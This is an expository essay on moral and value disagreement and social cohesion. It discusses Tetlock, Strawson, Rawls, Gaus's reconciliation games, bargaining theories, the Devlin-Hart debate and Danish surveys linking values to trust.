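In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy called Johnny or use it for equipment and salaries. Average outrage was 1.51 when the director quickly decided to save Johnny, but 3.43 when he saved him after long thought. Other participants, who read that the director had one liver and two dying boys, were less outraged when he decided slowly than when he decided quickly. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that merely considering a price for a sacred value offends people.

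A simpler explanation is that people who hesitate usually think their options are close. A director who hesitates between two boys is right to think so, but one who hesitates between a boy and new equipment seems not to care enough about the boy. Participants might therefore have thought Johnny's life was worth far more than a million dollars without thinking it was beyond price. People are also more flexible than their outrage suggests. Tetlock (2003) reports that they often accept a trade between a sacred value and money when someone describes it as routine or as a tragic choice.

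Even so, the first experiment identifies a difference that most surveys of values would miss. Two women could both give life the highest rating on Schwartz and Bardi's questionnaire, even if one would never put a price on it and the other would accept a high price. They would disagree when writing rules for a hospital budget or a market in kidneys.

People also differ in whether they think moral claims can be true independently of what anyone believes. Goodwin and Darley (2008) studied this in three experiments, reported in *The psychology of meta-ethics*. In one method, they told participants that someone else had rejected a moral statement they accepted, and asked whether that person had to be mistaken. According to Beebe's summary, people treated ethical statements as more objective than statements about taste or social convention, and almost as objective as scientific ones. Responses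 varied considerably between individuals and between issues. In later work, Goodwin and Darley found that people treat a moral claim as more objective when they think others agree with it.

The method has limits. *Exploring Metaethical Commitments* reports that the answers vary with the moral claim and with whether the people who disagree are similar to each other. For example, someone may say that two people from distant cultures can both be right but that two neighbours cannot. The two studies in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) also found that younger participants treated ethical statements as less objective than older ones did.

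Suppose two neighbours both believe that it is wrong to eat meat. One thinks that this is a fact, and the other thinks that it is true only for those who accept it. They share a value and both avoid meat, but only the first will think that other people are making a mistake when they eat it. If Goodwin and Darley are right about the effect of agreement, immigration or a heated public debate could change how people hold a moral belief. People who discover that many of their neighbours disagree with them may keep the belief but begin to treat it as an opinion rather than a fact.

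### Several meanings and several types

Some AI researchers also object to treating values as a list of fixed items. In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) distinguish pluralism in content from pluralism in concept. A pluralist in content accepts several values, such as fairness and liberty, but gives each a single definite meaning. A pluralist in concept thinks that each value has many meanings, built up through a history of use and conflict. For example, a child learning what "fair" means hears both that effort deserves reward and that everyone should get the same, and these ideas conflict whenever one child has done more of the work.

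Pock and colleagues apply the distinction to large language models, AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text. They argue that such a model already reflects the many meanings of fairness in its training data, and that developers remove some of that variety when they train it towards one meaning. Their claim that a single conception of any value is unattainable goes too far. Hanel and colleagues found that students in Brazil and Britain usually linked the same behaviour to the same values, so the meanings must overlap a good deal.

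In *The heterogeneity of human value types*, an online essay from 2022, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that AI researchers who represent everything a person wants as a quantity of utility ignore important differences between types of value. He imagines a working mother who tells a household AI system that she likes chocolate croissants, her baby's safety, promotions at work and going to Mass on Sundays. The system could give each a weight, but Miller thinks it would serve her better if it also knew that one is a taste in food and another a religious commitment.

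He lists six ways in which types of value differ: how willing people are to trade them, how well they predict a person's other values, how often people exaggerate them to impress others, how much they are inherited genetically, how they spread through a culture, and how they change with age. Most of these would help someone guess what the mother values now or will value in ten years. Willingness to trade matters more for deciding what to do, because it determines whether enough croissants could ever make up for missing Mass.

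Miller says he is writing about differences within one person. But people can also disagree about which type a value belongs to, as Tetlock's libertarians and socialists did about organs and votes. Three guests at a party may all refuse a ham sandwich, one because she is a Muslim, one because he is watching his cholesterol and one because she dislikes the taste. A list of their preferences would record the same refusal three times. If the host offered each of them fifty dollars to eat it, the second and third guests would probably accept and the first would probably be insulted.

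## Shared rules without shared values

The three guests who refused the ham sandwich could all vote for a rule against bringing ham to the office party, even though a different value would lead each of them to support it. The two sisters, by contrast, shared a value but could not share a rule.

People with different values can live under a ban on ham because it burdens nobody much. It is less obvious that they can live under the same rules about violence, lying or property.

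### Conflicting ideals of life

*Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (Strawson, 1961) starts from the pictures people form of the best way to live. People may admire devotion to others, personal honour, contemplation, power or luxury. The same person may find several of these captivating at different times, depending on his age, health and recent reading. Strawson doubts that anyone could combine them into one ideal without destroying their character. He recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the novelist D. H. Lawrence met and tried to sympathise with each other's view of life, but failed. Strawson thinks a spectator could say that each man was right, and could want both attitudes to go on existing in conflict.

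Almost any ideal needs some kind of society. Even a hermit depends on other people not to rob him. A society needs its members to meet certain expectations fairly regularly, and Strawson first locates morality in the rules that make a society possible. On this interpretation, which he calls minimal, morality is "a kind of public convenience", a condition of everything that matters but not something that matters in itself. A monk and a banker can both have reason to keep the rules against theft and assault, even if each thinks the other lives by the wrong ideal.

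Strawson regards the minimal interpretation as useful but inadequate, partly because the only people enforcing a society's rules may be its dominant group. A slave has an interest in having some rules, since nobody can live without them, but the actual rules may do nothing for him. Strawson thinks such a slave has hardly any moral obligation to obey. He therefore adds two conditions. Each person must benefit from some of the demands the system makes on others, and most people under the system must sincerely acknowledge some obligations to others. A skilful hypocrite could profit from the system while acknowledging none, but the system would not exist if everyone did this.

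These conditions limit how much moral systems can differ. Strawson expects almost all of them to include some duty to help others, some duty not to injure them, and some form of honesty. He also expects an abstract kind of justice, by which nobody may press a claim while refusing to acknowledge the same kind of claim from others. De Mesel and Cuypers (2024), in *Strawson's Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes*, point out that justice follows from the idea that moral claims are reciprocal, whereas the other three depend on general facts about human beings, such as how easily people are hurt and deceived.

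Strawson's list is similar to Bok's, and it suggests that the monk and the banker share some values even though they disagree about what life is for, since neither wants to be attacked or cheated. Strawson's argument for common rules therefore still depends on common values, but these are a few interests so basic that hardly anyone would mention them in describing an ideal life.

Beyond that minimum, different groups can have their own moral codes, such as medical ethics or a military code of honour. Their members are also subject to the common morality of the wider society, which becomes more important when groups overlap and people move freely between them. Strawson preferred a liberal society, in which no single ideal determines the common morality, and he recognised that this made him an enemy of people who want their own ideal to guide everyone's life. They could fairly reply that a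 liberal society suits people who enjoy variety, as he did, better than it suits them.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Rawls hoped that people with different ideals could agree on principles of justice, which go well beyond Strawson's minimum. He called this an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles from within different moral and religious views. *Political Liberalism* (1993) gives the example of a religious doctrine on which faith must be free, a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and a loose collection of values with no system behind it. People with any of these views could support freedom of conscience for moral reasons of their own. These moral reasons distinguish an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, a peace that rests only on compromise.

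Rawls also expected citizens to share some reasons. When they argue about basic political questions, they should appeal to political values that others can accept, such as equal liberty. A believer may support freedom of conscience because of her scripture, but she should be able to defend that freedom to an atheist without appealing to scripture.

Other philosophers dropped this requirement. Vallier (2022), in *The Social Philosophy of Gerald Gaus*, distinguishes two schools. Consensus theorists think that only shared reasons, or reasons that everyone can assess by shared standards, can justify a rule to the public. Convergence theorists think different reasons can justify a rule to different people. Suppose a town considers closing its shops on Sundays. Churchgoers want to keep the Sabbath, shop workers want a day off, and people on the high street want less traffic. A consensus theorist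 would ignore the Sabbath and ask whether rest and less traffic are good enough reasons for everyone. A convergence theorist would count all three reasons and ask whether each resident has at least one that is good enough for her.

Convergence also allows more reasons against a rule. A Jewish shopkeeper who already closes on Saturdays has a religious reason to object to closing on Sundays as well, and her objection may be decisive even if none of her neighbours shares it. Fewer rules can be justified when people can reject them for more reasons. This may help explain why Gaus, the leading convergence theorist, thought that public justification favours limited government and markets.

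According to Vallier, Gaus came to this position gradually. In his early work he sometimes wrote as if only shared reasons could count. He later decided that justice is meant to settle conflicting claims, and that its principles cannot do this if they ignore the reasons people actually have for making those claims. He also argued that it is appropriate to blame someone for breaking a rule only if they could have seen, from their own beliefs and values, that they should keep it. If they reject the only reasons for the rule, they will resent the blame and feel no guilt.

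People do not always blame one another in this way. Barrett and colleagues found that a sincere belief was no excuse for hitting weak people. Gaus could reply that he counts the reasons a person would recognise after a respectable amount of thought, not whatever she happens to believe. This is sensible, but it lets her neighbours decide what she would recognise, and they may be tempted to conclude that she would agree with them.

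People who share a rule for different reasons can also disagree about how it applies to new cases. The three guests at the office party agreed on a rule against ordinary ham. If somebody brings a low-fat ham, the guest with high cholesterol may no longer object. If somebody brings ham-flavoured crisps that contain no meat, only the guest who dislikes the taste will want to ban them.

### Agreeing about cases

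The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people often manage with even less agreement. In "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995), he observed that people can agree on a decision, or on a modest rule, without agreeing on any general theory that would justify it. For example, people may support protecting endangered species because they believe in duties to nature, because they worry about the stability of ecosystems, or because a rare plant might contain a useful drug. Rawls moved to more abstract principles when people disagreed about particular questions, whereas Sunstein recommends that people who disagree about principles look for agreement on particulars. He also sees saying little as a form of respect, since a judge who decides a case on narrow grounds does not have to tell the losing side that its deepest beliefs are false.

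The best-known example comes from the bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Jonsen was a member of the national commission that the US Congress set up in 1974 to recommend rules for research on human subjects, and Toulmin worked with it. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they reported that the commissioners, who had different religions and professions, usually agreed about which kinds of research were acceptable but appealed to different principles to explain why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be more certain about particular cases than about the principles that are supposed to justify their judgments.

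Their report has some limits as evidence. They were defending casuistry, a method of moral reasoning that compares cases, so they had a reason to emphasise this part of the commission's experience. The commission also published the Belmont Report, which endorses three general principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The commissioners evidently could agree on principles that were abstract enough. Eleven government-appointed commissioners are also likely to disagree less than a whole population. The oncologist and the family of the woman with pancreatic cancer disagree about the case itself, so they have no shared verdict that they could hold without agreeing on the reasons for it.

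### Going one's own way

Gaus considers what happens when people disagree about the rule itself. He imagines two people, Alf and Betty, who have reached different conclusions about what justice requires. Suppose they are doctors on the same ward. Alf thinks a doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis, and Betty thinks a doctor should tell the family and let them decide what the patient hears.

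Many people assume that if someone concludes that everyone ought to do something, he ought to do it himself even if nobody else does. Gaus cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who compares morality in this respect to brushing one's teeth, which is worth doing whether or not others do. If Alf thinks this way, his first choice is for both doctors to follow his rule, his second is to follow it alone, and his third is for Betty alone to follow it, since at least somebody would be doing the right thing. His last choice is for both to follow Betty's rule. Betty ranks the outcomes by the same reasoning, but favors her own rule.

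Gaus calls this the Go Your Own Way Game. In the table, the first number in each cell is Alf's ranking and the second is Betty's, with 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst. The numbers show only the order of preference, so a 4 does not mean twice as good as a 2.

| | Betty tells the patient | Betty tells the family |
|---|---|---|
| **Alf tells the patient** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **Alf tells the family** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |

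If Betty tells patients, Alf gets 4 by telling patients and 2 by telling families. If she tells families, he gets 3 by telling patients and 1 by telling families. He therefore does better by following his own rule, telling patients, whatever she does. Betty also does better by following her own rule, telling families. She gets 3 rather than 1 if Alf tells patients, and 4 rather than 2 if he tells families. The only equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which neither can do better by changing alone, is the one in which each follows their own rule.

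This outcome gives both doctors their second choice, and no other outcome in the table is better for both. But the table leaves out how the doctors respond to each other's conduct. Alf thinks Betty is wronging her patients every day, and she thinks he is being cruel to his. People usually punish what they see as wrongdoing, if only with gossip or insults, and Gaus cites evidence that people punished for acts they consider innocent tend to retaliate. The two doctors may then get trapped in a feud that leaves both worse off. Gaus compares this further stage to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result worse for both than cooperation.

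### Reconciling on a rule

Now suppose that both doctors think a ward can treat its patients justly only if it has one rule. Without one, a patient whose doctor says nothing can't tell whether the news is good or the doctor has spoken to her family. Alf and Betty each still think their own rule is better, but each would rather share the other's rule than have none in common. Their third choice is for each to follow his or her own rule. The worst outcome is for each to follow the other's, because then they have no common rule and both do what they think is second best. Gaus calls this the Reconciliation Game.

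| | Betty tells the patient | Betty tells the family |
|---|---|---|
| **Alf tells the patient** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Alf tells the family** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

If both tell patients, Alf would fall from 4 to 1 by switching alone, and Betty would fall from 3 to 2. If both tell families, Alf would fall from 3 to 2 and Betty from 4 to 1. Both shared rules are therefore equilibria, but the other two outcomes are not. If each follows his or her own rule, for example, either can improve from 2 to 3 by adopting the other's rule.

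Neither doctor has changed their mind about which rule is right. The main difference from the first game is that each now ranks sharing the other's rule second instead of last. Alf and Betty now have a common value, since both value having a common rule. But this value doesn't settle which rule to have, and they can hold it without agreeing about honesty, families or what a dying person needs.

Which game people play depends on how important it is to them to have just relations with others, compared with acting alone on their own judgment, and on how much worse the other person's rule is by their own standards.

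An example with invented numbers shows how the answers combine. Suppose Alf gives 10 points to acting on his own rule, 6 to acting on Betty's, and 5 more to any outcome in which they share a rule. He would rather share Betty's rule, which is worth 11 to him, than follow his own alone, which is worth 10. If he thinks concealment is much worse and gives her rule only 2 points, sharing it is worth 7, so he will tell patients regardless of what she does. He would do the same if he still gave her rule 6 points but gave sharing only 3, because sharing her rule would then be worth 9.

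### How a rule can spread

The Reconciliation Game has two equilibria, so it does not predict which rule Alf and Betty will adopt. Gaus thinks a rule may spread through a larger group by a cascade. The benefit of sharing a rule increases as more people adopt it, so each new follower gives the rest a stronger reason to adopt it too. Eventually, even people who strongly prefer another rule and care little about reconciliation may do so.

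Suppose a hospital has ten doctors. The first will tell patients their diagnoses regardless of what the others do, the second will do so once one colleague does, the third once two do, and so on up to the tenth, who will wait for the other nine. The first doctor starts, the second follows, and soon all ten are telling patients. If each doctor had instead waited for five others, nobody would have started. This supports Gaus's suggestion that a more diverse population may sometimes agree on a rule more easily.

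The example also shows that a small change in one person can stop a cascade. If the fifth doctor waits for five colleagues instead of four, the process stops with four of the ten doctors telling patients. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point about riots, arguing that two crowds with almost identical members can behave very differently because of one person.

Which rule wins may therefore depend on who happened to move first. Vallier reports that Gaus accepted this and thought the winning rule could still have authority over everyone. But Gaus limited which rules could have that authority with what he called an eligible set. Each person's set contains the rules that she has good enough reason, from her own moral perspective, to accept as shared rules. Her perspective includes her categories and predictions as well as her values. History may determine which of the rules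 in everyone's eligible set wins, but it cannot give authority to a rule that is not in everyone's set.

Older social contract theories assume more agreement from the start. Rawls, for example, included only people who are willing to propose fair terms and keep to them if others do. In *Self-organizing moral systems*, Gaus objects that people disagree about justice and also about how far it requires them to reconcile their views with those of others. A theory that gives everyone the same answer to the second question removes some of the diversity it was meant to deal with.

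Gaus's approach has its own problems. If one doctor cannot accept any concealment and another cannot accept telling a patient against the family's wishes, neither rule is in everyone's eligible set. The tenth doctor adopted a rule she disliked because all her colleagues had, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether she has accepted it or given in.

### Compromising about what is right

Alf might object to reconciliation itself. If hiding a diagnosis from a patient is wrong, Betty's disagreement doesn't change that, and a rule that both doctors can accept may allow them to wrong patients. In *The disorder of public reason*, the philosopher David Enoch (2013) criticises Gaus from a similar position. According to Gaus, Enoch thinks it would be better if Alf and Betty fought over who is right.

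Gaus replies that justice is largely a matter of the relations between people, so nobody can achieve it alone. He takes this idea from Kant, who held that even good-natured people live without justice if each does whatever seems just to him, because they have no commonly accepted judge to settle their conflicting claims. Gaus concedes that this view of justice is controversial. He grants that it makes sense to treat justice as a quality of individual acts, but he argues that a diverse society will have more cooperation and less conflict if its members treat it as a relation.

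That is a reason to hope that people will see justice as Gaus does, but it does not show that he is right. Enoch's position is more convincing when the moral gap is large. An American abolitionist in 1850 had no reason to look for a rule that slaveholders could also accept. Gaus can agree, because a rule permitting slavery would be outside the eligible sets of abolitionists and enslaved people. Gaus's position is more convincing when the value of an act depends on what other people do. If patients on the ward learn that some doctors conceal bad news, they may stop believing good news from any doctor, and Alf's honesty will help his patients less than he hoped.

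Alf could accept Betty's rule and still argue against it. Gaus thinks continuing disagreement is useful because the best rule may change with circumstances. He suggests that rules against sex outside marriage may have served important purposes before effective contraceptives and antibiotics existed. When circumstances changed, people who had argued for sexual freedom since the nineteenth century already had an alternative to offer. He compares a society where everyone believes in the current rule to a farm with a single crop, which may do very well until the weather changes.

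### Bargaining over rules

The American philosopher Ryan Muldoon also thinks that people see the world from very different perspectives, but he would have them bargain. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a debate about his book *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, illustrates his proposal with Devils Tower, a huge rock in Wyoming. A Lakota believer may care much more about keeping climbers off the rock during certain rituals than about the right to preach in public. American law generally protects preaching better than it protects rituals on sacred land. Muldoon would let her trade something she values less for the climbers' absence. She and the climbers would not have to agree about whether the rock is sacred.

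Muldoon wants people to begin with any moral agreement they already have, bargain over the rest, and revise the bargain as they learn what living under it is like. The bargain must leave everyone better off by their own standards, and each group's share should reflect its contribution. People do not always need a bargain, however. Since 1995, the US National Park Service has asked climbers to stay off Devils Tower every June, and many have done so without getting anything in return.

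Critics in the Syndicate debate worry about bargaining power. Arnold Farr objects that Muldoon does not distinguish ordinary interests from demands to correct past injustice. The Lakota case illustrates this objection, because the Lakota would be paying to use land that the United States took from them.

Cynthia Stark argues that people's preferences can give them unequal power even if they are equal in wealth and status. She uses an example that Rawls took from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano in adjoining rooms. Matthew would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke prefers the reverse. Matthew's threat to play regardless is therefore more credible, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thought this was obviously unfair.

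Muldoon answers that everyone can veto a bargain, and that Luke owes nothing to a neighbour with whom he has no agreement. People also bargain about many things at once. If Matthew wants the right to make noise, he will have to give Luke something else in return, and he risks losing the cooperation of other neighbours if he refuses. This reply works for people who have something that others need. It is weaker for a small, poor group, since a veto is of little use to people who cannot do without an agreement.

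Power can decide the Reconciliation Game too. If Alf runs the ward and announces that he will tell patients no matter what, Betty's best response is to tell them as well, because she gets 3 instead of 2. She prefers this to having no common rule, so Gaus could say that the rule is in her eligible set. But if Alf can do the same in every dispute, Betty will always end up with a rule she can accept but never the one she wanted. This is a milder version of Strawson's worry about the dominant group.

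### When people refuse to reconcile

Fred D'Agostino raises a different problem for Muldoon, which is that some people do not want their opponents to benefit and may think them unworthy of any bargain. Muldoon hopes that such people will become more tolerant when they see how much a diverse society produces. D'Agostino replies that what counts as a benefit depends on a person's perspective. Someone who despises the other side may think that more money is poor compensation for having to treat them as equals. Muldoon largely accepts this and says he can only look for different ways to reduce the problem. He adds that segregation makes it worse, because people who live apart have fewer chances to cooperate.

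Gaus also accepts that deep polarisation prevents reconciliation. He partly blames national politics, which often requires one answer for everybody. The majority can then play a version of Go Your Own Way in which the minority has to follow it, until the other side wins an election. He points out that Democrats and Republicans still share many rules about property and bodily integrity, and that his own neighbourhood association stayed active although its members seemed politically divided, judging by their mix of hybrid cars and pickup trucks. He recommends sharing a few fundamental rules widely and leaving others to smaller networks of people with common problems. This would help with parking in a neighbourhood, but it helps less with abortion, because many opponents of abortion consider the rule against it fundamental.

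In *Minimal Morality* (2018), Michael Moehler proposes a moral theory with two levels. People who share enough moral ideals can live by a traditional morality based on them. People who share no ideals that could settle their dispute, and who may otherwise turn to violence, fall back on a minimal morality that appeals only to self-interest. It requires them first to let their opponents have a minimum standard of living, if there is enough to go round, and then to divide the rest according to bargaining power.

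Suppose two villages dispute 100 units of water. If they fight, they will waste 40 units, the stronger village will get 60 and the weaker will get nothing. A standard method, the Nash bargaining solution, starts from what each side would get without an agreement. If each unit of water is worth the same to both villages, it equally divides the 40 units that peace would save, giving 80 units to the stronger village and 20 to the weaker. But suppose the weaker village needs 30 units to survive. Moehler's principle starts the villages at 60 and 30 and divides only the remaining 10 units, so they end with 65 and 35. He argues that the stronger village should accept this because neighbours who cannot meet their basic needs have a reason to use violence.

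Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, doubt that self-interest alone can justify this principle. They model Moehler's argument as a repeated game in which players must coordinate on how to divide resources, and find that his conclusion depends on assumptions beyond the standard theory of rational choice. The villages illustrate part of the difficulty. Both 80–20 and 65–35 are better for each village than the 60–0 that would follow a fight, so wanting to avoid a fight does not by itself favour either division. The need to survive favours 65–35, but only if the weaker village is desperate enough, and strong enough, to make the stronger one regret leaving it with 20.

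Moehler also assumes that people prefer peace on almost any terms. His theory therefore excludes anyone who would rather fight than give up a moral principle, although such people cause some of the worst conflicts in a diverse society. *Between Traditional and Minimal Moralities* (2019) accepts his basic account but argues that minimal morality supports only very limited cooperation. It proposes intermediate levels of morality for people who share some moral ideals but not enough for a traditional morality. The two villages might, for instance, agree on a rule against poisoning wells and a way to hear complaints about it, but still disagree about who deserves the water.

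## Whether a society needs a shared morality to hold together

Two villages can share a rule against poisoning wells while disagreeing about nearly everything else, but the British judge Patrick Devlin thought a society needs more agreement than that to last. He believed its members must also agree about much of private life, including sex and marriage, and that they may use the criminal law to protect that agreement.

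### Devlin's argument

In 1957, a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that the law stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting men in private. The committee thought the criminal law should protect people from harm, exploitation and corruption, and that private immorality was not its business. Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture, "The Enforcement of Morals". *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality* points out that the judge James Fitzjames Stephen had defended a view similar to Devlin's nearly a century earlier.

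Devlin argued that a society consists partly of shared ideas. He thought that people who stop agreeing about good and evil will drift apart, even if they still share a territory and a government. In his view, a society may protect whatever it needs in order to exist. It needs a shared morality as much as it needs a government, so it may punish immorality just as it punishes treason.

Devlin thought the law should allow as much freedom as a society can safely tolerate, even if some sins go unpunished. He also wanted it to respect privacy where possible and be slow to act on new questions, because one generation often tolerates what the last did not. He proposed that a society considers something immoral if twelve people chosen at random for a jury would unanimously agree that it is after discussing it, not merely if a majority dislikes it.

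Under this test, the law could enforce much less morality in a diverse society than Devlin expected. Twelve Londoners chosen at random today would probably agree about fraud and cruelty to children, but not about divorce, abortion or homosexuality. Devlin could say that their disagreement is a sign of danger, but he would need evidence that societies with such disagreements tend to break down.

### Hart's reply

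The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked for that evidence in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He agreed that every society needs some shared moral rules, such as those against violence, theft and deceit. But he saw no reason to think that a society also needs its current rules about sex.

Hart thought Devlin's argument could mean two things. It might be a causal claim that societies break down when their members abandon a shared morality. Devlin offered hardly any historical evidence for this, and Hart compared it to the Roman emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality causes earthquakes. Or Devlin might be defining a society by the morality it has at a particular moment. Any moral change would then destroy the society, but only in the sense that a slightly different one would replace it, and nobody needs a criminal law to prevent that. By this definition, Australians destroyed their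 society when most of the people who used to name obedience as an important quality in children stopped naming it.

The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* explains that Hart distinguished the causal claim, which he called the disintegration thesis, from a "conservative thesis". The latter holds that a majority may defend its moral environment because it values that environment, even if society would survive without it. This position doesn't depend on predicting that society would collapse, but it gives up the comparison with treason. It also doesn't explain why only the majority may use prisons to defend its moral environment, when minorities value theirs too.

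Devlin's defenders can reply that he never said every immoral act endangers society. As Bassham restates the argument, immoral acts belong to a type that can weaken or destroy society, even if a particular act does no damage. Devlin gave the example of drunkenness. One man who gets drunk at home every night does not threaten society, but half the population doing so would. But almost anything could destroy a society if everyone did it. If everyone took a vow of celibacy, the country would be empty in about a century, yet that does not justify banning such vows. A legislator needs to know how many people are likely to do something and what would happen if they did.

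Parliament adopted the committee's main recommendation for England and Wales in 1967, and neither country has disintegrated. Devlin's defenders might say that the damage takes longer to appear, but that claim is hard to test without a time limit. Hart also suggested in a later article that the alternative to a shared sexual morality might be several mutually tolerant groups with different moralities, and many large cities now fit that description.

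Lacey (2022) reports in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* that criminal law theorists in the mid-1960s generally thought Hart had won. But in a 2013 journal issue marking the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book, well over half of the contributors thought Devlin had the better of the argument. One can see why without accepting the disintegration thesis. Devlin observed that hardly anyone would leave cruelty to animals to private conscience, which suggests that the law does enforce some moral judgments. Hart answered that such laws exist to prevent animals from suffering, not to stop people being wicked. Neither point has much to do with whether a society would survive without such laws.

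The debate therefore supports a short list of shared rules, similar to Strawson's or Bok's. A society probably also needs some settled rule on matters such as marriage and inheritance, so that people know who is married to whom and who inherits property. But many different rules would work, and people can follow one without thinking it is the best.

### Shared values and political unity

Modern governments more often appeal to shared values than to a shared sexual morality. *The Role of Values for Social Cohesion* (Nowack and Schoderer, 2020) gives several examples. The British government told schools to teach "fundamental British values" after unverified rumours that Islamists were indoctrinating pupils in Birmingham. Kenya set up a commission to promote national identity and values after the violence that followed its 2007 election.

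A Canadian commission tried a similar approach in 1991, when many people in Quebec wanted independence. It listed seven values that it said Canadians of all backgrounds shared, including fairness, dialogue, tolerance, compassion and attachment to the natural environment. Houston (1996), in *Multiculturalism and a Politics of Persistence*, cites Dwight Boyd's objection that such a list hides differences in how people interpret the values and tends to make the dominant group's interpretation the standard.

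The Canadian philosopher Wayne Norman made a more basic objection to what he called "the ideology of shared values" in a 1995 essay on Quebec. He argued that shared values are neither necessary nor sufficient for political unity, even if people interpret them the same way.

Quebec is good evidence that shared values are not sufficient to hold a society together. Houston quotes the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who observed that the values of English-speaking and French-speaking Canadians had converged markedly over thirty years, while nationalist feeling in Quebec had grown. In the 1995 referendum on independence, less than two percentage points separated the two sides. Kymlicka explains that Quebecers did not need to stay in Canada for the sake of their principles of justice, since their own state could respect the same principles. He thinks the same is true of the Flemish in Belgium. Norway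 and Sweden, which separated in 1905, have very similar values today, but hardly anyone in either country wants to reunite.

Shared values may still have helped Canadian unity by slowing the growth in support for independence. Secession also differs from the breakdown Devlin feared. An independent Quebec would have had courts, schools and taxes, and most of its people would have kept treating their neighbours as before.

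It is harder to show that shared values are unnecessary, because any two groups share some. Swiss Catholics and Protestants fought a short civil war in 1847 and then lived in one federal state for generations while disagreeing about religion and education. They evidently did not need the same view of the good life, but both probably valued peace and prosperity.

Some people think that a common citizenship, rather than a shared morality, holds a society together. Houston doubts this too, because people belong to a country in different ways. An immigrant to the United States may think of herself as an individual with constitutional rights, while a Navajo may belong to the country through a nation that governs itself. Houston recommends persistent efforts to get to know people who are different. She also points out that people who demand special treatment are often trying to take part. For example,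 Sikhs asked the Royal Canadian Mounted Police for an exemption from its headgear rules because they wanted to join.

### What surveys have found

Political theorists disagree about which values a country needs its people to share. Nationalists such as David Miller emphasise a national culture, liberals emphasise basic principles of justice, and multiculturalists emphasise respect for difference. *Do Shared Values Promote Social Cohesion?* (Breidahl, Holtug and Kongshøj, 2018) tested these views with a 2014 survey of 1,282 adults in Denmark.

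Researchers used 25 statements to measure support for four sets of values. Conservative nationalists think, for example, that everyone in Denmark should follow Danish traditions and that Christianity should be fundamental in schools. Liberal nationalists think that new citizens should know Danish history and culture. Supporters of liberal citizenship emphasise voting, free speech and equal opportunity. Multiculturalists think that a mix of religions is best for a country and that Muslim women should be free to wear headscarves at work. One person could score highly on several sets.

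The table shows how many people in each group trusted others wholly or somewhat. The first figure is for people who scored above the median on that set of values, and the figure in brackets is for everyone else.

| | Trust people they meet for the first time | Trust ethnic Danes | Trust immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative nationalism | 54% (72%) | 81% (83%) | 47% (72%) |
| Liberal nationalism | 55% (68%) | 81% (83%) | 46% (72%) |
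| Liberal citizenship | 64% (61%) | 83% (81%) | 63% (57%) |
| Multiculturalism | 70% (57%) | 86% (78%) | 75% (47%) |

Breidahl and colleagues also measured solidarity, meaning support for public help for people in general, the worse off, and immigrants. Multiculturalism still went with more trust and solidarity on all six measures after they controlled for age, education, gender, political position and scores on the other sets of values. Both kinds of nationalism went with less trust in immigrants and less solidarity with them, and neither had a significant link to trust in ethnic Danes. The last result is a problem for nationalists, who expect people attached to the national culture to trust their fellow nationals more.

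It is unsurprising that multiculturalists trusted immigrants more, because someone who wants Muslim women to be free to wear headscarves at work probably already thinks well of immigrants. But this does not easily explain why multiculturalists also trusted ethnic Danes more.

The survey also asked people how far they believed other Danes shared their values. Among the 27% who answered "to a high degree", 54% trusted people they met for the first time, compared with 66% of the rest. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for other factors, partly because nationalists were more likely than multiculturalists to think others shared their values. Conservative nationalists who thought so showed more solidarity with the worse off than other conservative nationalists did, as nationalist theory predicts. The effect was too small to make up for their generally lower solidarity.

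Breidahl and Gustavsson (2022), in *Can we trust the natives?*, used data collected in the same year from 518 immigrants and descendants of immigrants from Turkey, Pakistan, Iraq, Lebanon and the former Yugoslavia. Those who felt wholly Danish trusted native Danes and other immigrants more than those who felt hardly Danish at all. Believing that other Danes shared their values made no significant difference to either kind of trust. Neither did support for gender equality, gay rights and voting, which Danish politicians often describe as Danish values. Breidahl and Gustavsson compare this to supporters of a football team, who may disagree about almost everything, including the team's tactics, and still help one another because they support the same side.

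The Danish researchers also cite research from the Netherlands and the United States in which people who felt attached to their country trusted others more, while people who thought it superior to other countries trusted others less. A feeling of belonging may therefore matter more than agreement, although only a third of the immigrants and descendants they contacted for their own study took part.

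Comparisons between countries give more support to the idea that shared values help hold a society together. Beugelsdijk and Klasing (2016), in *Diversity and trust*, found less trust in countries where people's values were more diverse, especially their views on redistributing income and on the government's role in markets. Nowack and Schoderer object that these are political attitudes rather than values. If they are right, the finding may mean that people trust one another less when they disagree about what the state should do, even if they all value fairness and prosperity.

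In later research, Beugelsdijk, Klasing and Milionis compared regions within countries to separate the effect of values from that of national institutions. According to the University of Groningen's *Polarised social values harm economic development*, regions of Europe with more polarised values had weaker economies. But a poor region can still hold together, and poverty may itself polarise values. Nowack and Schoderer describe the evidence that sharing values increases trust and cohesion as "scarce and inconclusive", which still seems a fair summary.

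Most of these surveys are cross-sectional, meaning that they question people at one time, so they can't show whether multicultural values make people trusting, trusting people find multicultural values attractive, or something else, such as a secure childhood, produces both. Researchers could learn more by questioning the same people repeatedly over many years to see whether their values or their trust changes first.

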